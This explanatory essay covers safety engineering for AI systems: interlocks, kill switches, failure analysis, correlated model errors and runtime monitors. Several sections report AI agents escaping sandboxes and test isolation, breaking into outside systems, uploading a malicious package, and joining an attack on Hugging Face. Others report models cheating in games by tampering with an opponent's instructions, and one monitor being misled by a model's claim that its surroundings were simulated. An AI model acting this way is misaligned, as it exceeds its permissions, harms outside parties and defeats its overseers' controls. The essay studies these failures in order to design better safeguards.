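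Several barriers are better than one, but it is hard to calculate how much better. If three barriers each stopped 99 of every 100 attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in a million would get through all three. But an agent skilled enough to get past the first barrier is more likely than average to get past the second, so the failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli had a similar doubt about separately written versions of a program. Unlike the robot's skill, which had no effect on whether the light curtain worked, an agent's skill matters because its barriers are software, and writing and altering software is one of the things it does best.

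A general-purpose model would threaten these barriers only if it were skilled at attacking computers, and a program with only that skill would threaten them too. Generality causes a different problem because an agent that does many kinds of work needs more connections, and simply blocking any of them would also prevent harmless uses.

### Four tests that were not isolated

The models in the Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier had no barrier to overcome, because a misconfiguration had left their tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) counts four such incidents, all in tests that one outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

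This is like a boiler leaving the factory without the relief valve that everyone believes is fitted. A network block is one of the few safeguards on an AI system that engineers can check easily, by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test. Doing this before each run would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

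Nobody noticed the four incidents when they happened. Anthropic found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In that fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abort its task, so it had no safe state to go to, and it then broke into outside systems. In an earlier experiment by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, an instruction that let models skip impossible tasks greatly reduced cheating. Giving a model a way to give up takes the designer little effort, but it helps only if the model will use it.

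Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught this behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems had installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. This kind of monitor fails the first condition because it relies on the model's account of the danger instead of detecting the danger directly. It also nearly fails the fifth, since the model can influence the result without changing the monitor's code.

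The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with the same model in July, but no interlock was in place to fail. Anthropic explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic has since added monitoring, strengthened its own test environments, and set requirements that partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. In October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported further unintended actions on real websites, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access is cruder than monitoring, but much easier to check.

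### From two and a half hours to 35 seconds

OpenAI's first upgrades after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the network restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that this argument assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

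The second assumption was correct. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at it 3 minutes later. But stopping the run took two and a half hours. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch had failed. The network restriction failed a different condition, as it was too complicated to test fully, so its gap remained despite OpenAI's checks since July.

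OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It now trains its leading models without any internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. These attacks can find gaps but can't show that none remain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, calls safety cases a goal to build towards and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

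The new emergency stop is closer to a traditional interlock. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that is connected to every research job running a model and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The halt takes effect in the machinery that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their program. This suggests that earlier stops depended on such programs and so were not fully independent of what they had to stop. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models' output stops too, just as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure.

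Staff can test this halt by using it and timing the result. They don't need to know what the agents were doing, so the halt works equally well for a narrow task and a broad one. The 35-second delay comes from how the system stores recent permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

As with the light curtain, however, the time that matters runs from the first danger until the machine stops. People have to interpret most alerts about an agent, unlike a broken light beam. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm, and the company expected them to pause the work if they couldn't. If both steps took the full time, a 35-second halt would add only about 1 percent to the total. The agents in July exchanged more than 500 messages an hour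 on average, so they could do a lot before anyone ordered a halt.

In one case, OpenAI's system stops a training run without waiting for a human decision: when monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. This works because the training is meant to be offline, so any connection is a clear sign that something is wrong. The same rule would be useless for an agent that searches the web, because it has to connect to do its job.

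Stopping the model's output also does not always leave things in a safe state. Some of the July agents had set up small automatic programs that kept sending information after the agents had finished. To stop everything, engineers would also have to find those programs and cancel any credentials the agents had used. Even an ordinary job can be unsafe to interrupt. An agent moving a company's records to a new system may have deleted the old copy before it finishes writing the new one. Database designers solved a version of this problem by grouping changes so that either all take effect or none do, but an agent working through many unrelated programs rarely has this protection.

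### Models that leave the sandbox less often

Despite the incidents, recent tests suggest that containment does not get steadily harder as models improve. In November 2026 Help Net Security reported results from a sandbox (an isolated environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, although Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security flaws. In an earlier simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

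A model's ability to get past a barrier is therefore separate from its tendency to try, and training can reduce the tendency while the ability grows. It is less clear how reassuring this is, because Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

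The risk also grows with the number of runs. At a rate of 3.1 percent, the chance that at least one of 100 independent runs would leave the sandbox is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent. Ordinary work should offer far fewer temptations than these scenarios, which Anthropic designed to be easy to escape from. But a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents at once, as OpenAI did in July, still needs a barrier that can contain an agent that tries to leave.

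### A stop and a rule about stopping

Developers can also try to train a model to let people stop it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

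An emergency stop cuts off the model's power or its permission to run, so it works whatever the model has learned. A rule against resisting shutdown is easy to confuse with an emergency stop because both are meant to stop the model, but the rule works only if the model follows it. Engineers can test a stop by pressing it, but to test the rule they have to sample the situations in which a model might resist. That testing has all the usual difficulties, including the possibility that the model recognises a test.

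As in *CheatBench*, agents did not always obey rules they understood. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face realised it was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents.

The rule is still worth having, because it can cover periods that a stop doesn't. During the two and a half hours before OpenAI ended the September run, a model that kept within the limits on its task would have stopped by itself. A model that doesn't interfere with its own controls also makes it much easier to meet the condition that a machine can't alter its interlock. But a developer may come to trust the rule and leave out the independent stop. AECL made a similar choice when it relied on the same software to set up the Therac-25's beam and to check that the beam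 was safe.

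## Can engineers still predict how the machine will fail?

Engineers could fit the right interlocks to the Therac-20 because they knew what a wrongly set beam would do to a patient. Engineers often identify such dangers by going through a machine part by part and asking how each part might fail. The standard method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces to the military technology of the 1940s.

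### Three ways for a valve to fail

Suppose a valve feeds gas to a boiler's burner. An engineer lists each way the valve can fail, how often each failure happens, what it leads to, and what protects people from it. The rates in this table are only illustrative.

| Failure mode | Failures per million hours | Effect | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks open | 2 | The burner stays at full heat and the pressure climbs | Relief valve |
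| Sticks closed | 5 | The burner goes out and the factory loses its steam | Spare boiler |
| Leaks when shut | 10 | Gas collects in the furnace and may explode when the burner lights | Second shut-off valve, and a fan that clears the furnace first |

At these rates, a valve that works 8,000 hours a year will stick open about once in 60 years. If the relief valve fails to open one time in 100, the two failures will coincide about once in 6,000 years. An engineer who thinks that is too often can add a second relief valve.

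FMEA works well here because a valve has few moving parts, so engineers can list its failure modes on one page. Factories have also used thousands of identical valves, so engineers can get the rate of each kind of failure from their records, without having to predict which valve will stick or when. The multiplication is the weak point because it assumes that one valve's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. If a maintenance crew neglects both valves, the valves may fail together far more often than once in 6,000 years.

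### Wear and design faults

Engineers call wear a random failure because identical valves wear out at different, unpredictable times. A systematic failure comes from the design and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Khlaaf quotes the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, which says that such a failure can be removed only by changing factors such as the design or its documentation. A hospital could not have fixed a Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with faulty software, by replacing its computer with an identical one, because the new computer would have run the same program.

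Khlaaf argues that failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and similar methods are unsuitable for AI systems. These methods rely on measured rates of random failure and examine one component at a time, but software failures are systematic, and many arise from how components interact. She argues that the methods suit learned models even less well than other software, because learned models are so large and complex and their behaviour varies from run to run.

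Software can still have a meaningful failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, agree that programs don't wear out and that their faults are present from the start. But inputs arrive unpredictably, so a faulty program fails at some rate, which testers can measure if it is high enough. That rate depends on the mix of inputs, as with the program that recognised cats better than dogs. An engineer can put the rate in a table, but has to measure it again whenever the program gets a new kind of work, which happens all the time with a general-purpose model.

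### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Spare parts protect against wear because two valves seldom stick at the same moment. A second copy of a program doesn't protect against bugs, because both copies fail on the same input. Some designers therefore have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

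Suppose there are three versions and each fails on one run in a million (*p* = 10⁻⁶). If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹²

A system that runs once a second would then fail about once every 90 million hours. If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, it would fail about once every 280 hours. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on programmers making different mistakes when they work separately.

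Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs.

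Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The students were told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, the program had to recognise when three radar points lay on a straight line. Seen from one point, the other two are then either in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Hardware can have shared design faults too, and they mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration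 affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. However, the version by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. They conclude that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the result.

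Butler and Finelli argued that tests can disprove that two versions of a program fail independently, but can't prove it if the software is very reliable. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would expect the two versions to fail together once in 10 billion hours, which is a thousand times too optimistic.

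### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI agents the original missile specification. They tried 23 models in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. Of these 48 programs, 27 made no errors on a million further inputs. The other 21 make 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In many of these 121 pairs, the two programs came from different companies' agents.

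Most of the shared failures came from one geometric calculation. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents used the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, so the program can wrongly report that they don't fit.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one poor program caused more than half of the individual failures, and the other two members of a group could easily outvote it. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three members shared, so the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

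A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit from voting. It tested twelve models on 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

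### Different models, the same wrong answers

Models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 349 on another. In the smaller group, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different designs.

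Random choice is a weak baseline, because many questions have one especially tempting wrong option that people would also choose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, often for this reason. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

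Mathematics problems without answer options avoid this difficulty. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 such problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2 percent. A standard statistical estimate, based on how often each pair of models failed together, was only 2.3 percent. An engineer who checked models only in pairs would therefore have underestimated how often they all fail at once. However, the 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, and some of those may reflect errors in the answer key, which would make every model appear wrong.

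Shared mistakes also make one model less useful for checking another. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models that were less accurate than the judges themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would also have given. Several of the studies of cheating and rule-following described earlier used AI judges.

The students' programs shared mistakes even though they had only one job. Generality spreads the effects of such mistakes, because many organisations can use the same few models for different work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the employers had ranked people at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have missed every interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent missed every interview. Some of those applicants were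 presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

### Consistent or erratic?

Users could manage a model's failures more easily if they knew which tasks it would get right. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the language models of the time did worse on questions that people found harder but also made mistakes on easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking. Users could not assume, as we usually do with people, that a model able to solve hard problems would also get easy ones right. The newer models in the study also tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided the question. All of those models are now long out of date.

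Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model makes the same mistake each time it attempts a task. They divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. The average squared error is 4 in both cases, but in the second case all of it comes from variance.

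The researchers gave each task to models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini at least 30 times. The tasks included science questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was erratic. This pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task, so the fact that harder tasks take more steps doesn't fully explain it. In one family of models, the larger models were more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest questions.

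Repetition helps against erratic errors, as it does against wear. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from a model, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But an agent that has already deleted a file can't average that action with better ones. It is also hard to write an FMEA table for an agent that may go wrong in a different way each time.

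Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from tasks with clear correct answers, and they acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong goal. However, the hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a common aim.

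### Cheating in one game but not another

Some failures are consistent in one setting and absent in another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games and automatically recorded when a model used them. In solo games, a model could open a file that contained the solution or exploit a bug in the rules. In two-player games, it could read or change its opponent's private instructions. For five of the twelve models, the table gives the share of runs in which the model did each of these things.

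| Model | Opened the solution | Exploited a bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Changed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |

Of the twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bugs least often but changed its opponent's instructions most often. A tester who looked only for exploited bugs would have thought it the safest. Each rate of bug exploitation comes from only about 25 runs, and Roth and colleagues admit that a model might open a file out of curiosity or exploit a bug by accident. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the rates range from 0 to 60 percent.

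Some patterns held within a game. Most models cheated more as the games got harder, and a model that had cheated once in a series of word games almost always cheated again. A record of failures therefore helps engineers predict similar failures, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do in a different kind of task.

### Failures that look like success

Engineers can often cope with a failure they did not foresee if they can detect it when it happens. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on its wings. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish railways also ran two programs and turned the signals red when the results differed. Neither system had to identify which program was wrong. But if both programs had the same fault,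 their outputs would match and the failure would go undetected.

A model's mistakes can be just as hard to see. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 medical cases in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. All seven did about equally well when the cases were neatly written. The researchers then rewrote the cases to sound more like real patients, with irrelevant details, strong emotions and contradictions. When a patient's account contradicted the clinical evidence, GPT-5 abandoned 27 percent of its correct judgments and DeepSeek abandoned 6 percent. Emotional language made GPT-5 worse at picking out the relevant facts but made Gemini 3 Pro better.

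Extra medical training, which a developer might expect to help, raised the share of correct judgments that one small model abandoned from 27 to 50 percent. Another model, compressed to run on cheaper hardware, rarely changed its judgments and so looked stable. But it did badly at extracting the relevant facts from the messy cases, so Shen and colleagues think its stability was a sign of failure. They used only about 40 cases for each kind of rewriting, so the exact rates are uncertain.

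A model can make one kind of failure visible by admitting that it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, measures how often models guess instead. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

A model that gave 30 wrong answers and declined 70 questions would have a hallucination rate of 30 percent. The testing firm Artificial Analysis published its autumn 2026 results on its *All evaluations* page. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 percent, but Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate.

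More capable models don't always guess less. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, the model that guessed least was a very small one, MiniCPM5-1B, with a rate of 1 percent. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each answered 38.8 percent of the questions correctly, but Llama gave false answers to 30 percent of all the questions and Gemma to 59 percent, because Llama declined to answer far more often. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its test, Anthropic's model led mainly because it guessed less, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because they knew more.

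Developers therefore seem to have considerable control over how readily a model guesses. A test that counts only correct answers encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. *AA-Omniscience* deducts marks for wrong answers, which removes that incentive. But a model that declines too often is less useful. GPT-oss-20B declined to answer 56 percent of the questions in *KGHaluBench*.

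These rates also depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reports that on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the company revised the hallucination rate it reported for the model on its own measure from 4.2 to 2 percent, saying it had made fixes to give a better estimate.

### Starting from the harm

When engineers can't list the ways a machine might fail, they can start from the harm and work backwards. Khlaaf recommends methods that examine the whole system. Rismani and colleagues adapted one such method for AI, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson helped to develop. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. Finally, they identify the control actions that could cause harm and ask how each might come about.

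Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems, including a learned controller for an insulin pump. A pump can do little except give insulin, so the list of its dangerous actions is short. One is giving a dose when the patient's blood sugar is already low. Analysts can list that action without knowing why a learned controller would take it, as with the Therac-20's beam.

Another of the systems generated images from text for artists planning videos. Rismani and colleagues found that the method's main steps still worked for AI, but needed adapting to models with opaque workings, uncertain abilities and complex outputs. People also disagree about which outcomes of an AI system count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a plane crash does. It is harder still to predict how an agent with a command line will fail, because it can take almost any action a computer allows, and the same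 action can be harmless in one job and disastrous in another.

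## Which controls survive when a general system is given a narrow job?

Engineers can let a general-purpose model run an insulin pump without understanding the model, because the pump has so few dangerous actions. They connect the model to the pump through a small program that rejects any dose above a set limit. The model may be able to discuss law and write software, but it can't use the pump to give a larger dose. The program also has to limit the total dose over several hours, because ten permitted doses in a row could be as dangerous as one large one.

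This approach limits the deployment instead of the model. Engineers restrict what the system can output or command, and a simple rule checks each action. A fixed limit, like the one on the moon rocket's adaptive controller, works when the same commands are always safe. On a moving vehicle, the safe command depends on the situation, since full throttle may be harmless on an empty road but fatal behind a queue of cars. Engineers then need a runtime monitor, a simple checker that watches the machine and switches to a safe fallback when the machine nears a limit.

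### Two controllers and a switch

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that performs well but is unverified, a safety controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to safely try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running.

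The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
2. The complex controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates whether the safety controller could still prevent harm after the machine had carried out that command.
4. If it could, the machine carries out the command. If not, the safety controller takes over.

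The monitor doesn't need to evaluate whether a command is good or predict what the complex controller will do later, because it will check the next command too. Engineers therefore need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the safety controller. A proof checker like Lean has the same advantage.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this design for cars, drones and robots that use general-purpose models. The paper describes it as separating capability from authority. The model can be as capable as its developers can make it, but it controls the machine only while the safety conditions hold. The monitor can also reject or modify a single command without replacing the controller, a milder response that the paper calls shielding.

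### When the monitor has to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond to the monitor. The stopping formula used earlier for the driverless car gives:

distance = 10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

The monitor must therefore take over while the obstacle is still more than 12 metres away, whether the complex controller was about to brake, swerve or speed up.

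The calculation assumes the car's speed is steady during the delay. If the complex controller has just started accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared, the car will reach 10.6 metres per second before the brakes respond and will need 13.3 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the designer also has to add the distance the car travels between checks, which is about a metre.

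The assumed braking rate matters more. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 18.7 metres to stop, so a monitor that waits until 12 metres will act too late. If the designer set the monitor for a wet road at all times, the car would have to slow to 7.9 metres per second to be able to stop within 12 metres, even in dry weather. Runtime monitors commonly have to restrict the machine more when they have less information about the situation.

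Other vehicles make the calculation harder because they move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position the car could soon reach. If any of these overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. The paper calls the switching logic the main challenge in a Simplex design. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use. The monitor is therefore specific to its use, even if the controller is general.

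### Monitors on aircraft

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standards organisation ASTM International has published a standard practice for it, F3269. A well-known example is Auto GCAS, which stops American fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the system's safety controller is a preset manoeuvre in which the plane rolls and pulls up. The "complex controller" is often a human pilot, who may have misjudged the plane's height or lost consciousness. The monitor only has to estimate accurately when it will be too late to pull up, whatever the reason the pilot is flying at the ground.

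The paper describes two approaches to the fallback. One is to verify the safety controller, the monitor and the switching rule thoroughly before the machine goes into use. The other is to check the fallback during operation. Before each step, the system works out an escape manoeuvre from the position the machine would reach and confirms that it is safe. If the system can't find a safe one, it uses the last manoeuvre that passed the check. The machine therefore always has a safe plan, provided it started with one.

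*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that runtime checks like these can keep a machine safe even if nobody has verified the backup controller. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

Even when a safety controller's takeover works, it can make the machine perform worse afterwards. In the traditional Simplex design, the safety controller keeps control permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). A delivery robot built this way would have to finish its round in a slow, cautious mode after meeting one awkward obstacle. Phan and colleagues add a rule for returning control to the complex controller, and retrain that controller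 on the mistakes that led to the switch. They tested the design on a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas.

### What a shell needs

A monitor and limits placed around the model can guarantee safety only if the system can measure the hazard in time, a safe fallback exists, and the limits cover every path to harm. The table compares four uses.

| Use | Can the system measure the hazard in time? | Is there a safe fallback? | Do the limits cover every path to harm? |
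|---|---|---|---|
| Car on city streets | Usually, from speed and distance | Usually, by stopping | Mostly, because the car acts only by moving |
| Insulin pump | Partly, from blood sugar readings | For a while, by giving a standard dose or none | Only if they also cover too little insulin |
| Medical advice in free text | Rarely, because harm depends on what the reader does | Often not, because refusing can also do harm | No |
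| Writing software | Rarely, because a fault may appear months later | Yes before release, by keeping the old version | Only while the program is isolated |

Even a car meets these conditions imperfectly. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, they endangered any child who might step out. A monitor that checked only the distance to obstacles would not have intervened, because the cars were not about to hit anything. A fallback can also be unsafe. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 was pulling over to the side of the road, which was supposed to be its safe response to a crash. Finally, a monitor can't brake for an obstacle that its sensors miss.

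Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can't turn every safety property into a runtime check. Some properties depend on the future or on a physical state that no sensor measures, and others take too long to calculate. Under their agenda, the monitor can tighten its limits as the system becomes less certain about its surroundings. Engineers can use tests to set the thresholds for this, but the researchers warn that these are not formal guarantees.

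Advice is much harder to bound. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. A filter could block any answer that names a drug dose, but the most dangerous answer may be a calm suggestion to rest, which the filter would let through. Refusing to answer isn't a safe state either, because the person may need to be told to call an ambulance.

When an agent writes software, the harm comes later, when the software runs somewhere else. An agent might write a program that deletes customer records after one year, although the law requires the company to keep them for seven. Every command in the program is permitted, and it runs without errors. The company can keep the program away from live data until someone has reviewed it, but once it is in use, the agent's monitor no longer controls what the program does.

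*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural from semantic constraints, which helps to tell which limits a shell can enforce. Structural constraints concern what is feasible, such as the capacity of a lorry or the number of beds in a hospital. Semantic constraints concern the content of an output, such as whether it is fair or suits a customer's preferences. A short program can reject any delivery plan that puts 22 tonnes on a 20-tonne lorry, but it can't reliably reject one that treats drivers unfairly. Dai and colleagues also warn that a prompt is not an enforceable constraint. A company that writes "never exceed 20 tonnes" in the model's instructions but has no separate check therefore doesn't have a shell.

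### A short list of acne treatments

One way to limit an AI system's advice is to make it choose from a list. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire, scan their face from five angles, and receive a treatment plan in about 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe oral medication, and it doesn't cover severe acne.

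Oversight loosens in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Review every case after the system has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ABC News, which relies on the company's own post, says that two physicians approve each early prescription and that the final sample is 10 percent of each month's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology instead mentions one physician and weekly reviews of the sample. The company says it can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, and no serious adverse events.

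These targets are weaker evidence than they may seem. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the rate is probably below 3 percent by the 3/*n* rule. If none of 500 does, it is probably below 0.6 percent. A system that physicians would agree with only 90 percent of the time in the long run would still have about a 6 percent chance of reaching the 95 percent target in a sample of 100. In the third stage, suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is seriously wrong. Reviewing 10 percent of them would catch such a mistake about once in ten months, unless the patient reported a problem first.

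The list is therefore the main protection for patients. Nolla describes acne treatment as low-risk, with decades of clinical evidence behind it, and that evidence doesn't depend on the AI system. The list also stays in force after the physicians stop approving each prescription. It would protect patients equally well whether the system choosing from it were a general-purpose model or a narrow one that only analyzed skin.

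However, the list doesn't prevent every harm. If a patient's spots are not acne, a mild cream may do no damage, but the delay in finding the real condition could. A patient may also forget to mention an allergy. The system has only the questionnaire and the face scan to go on, so it can miss a danger that a doctor in the room would notice.

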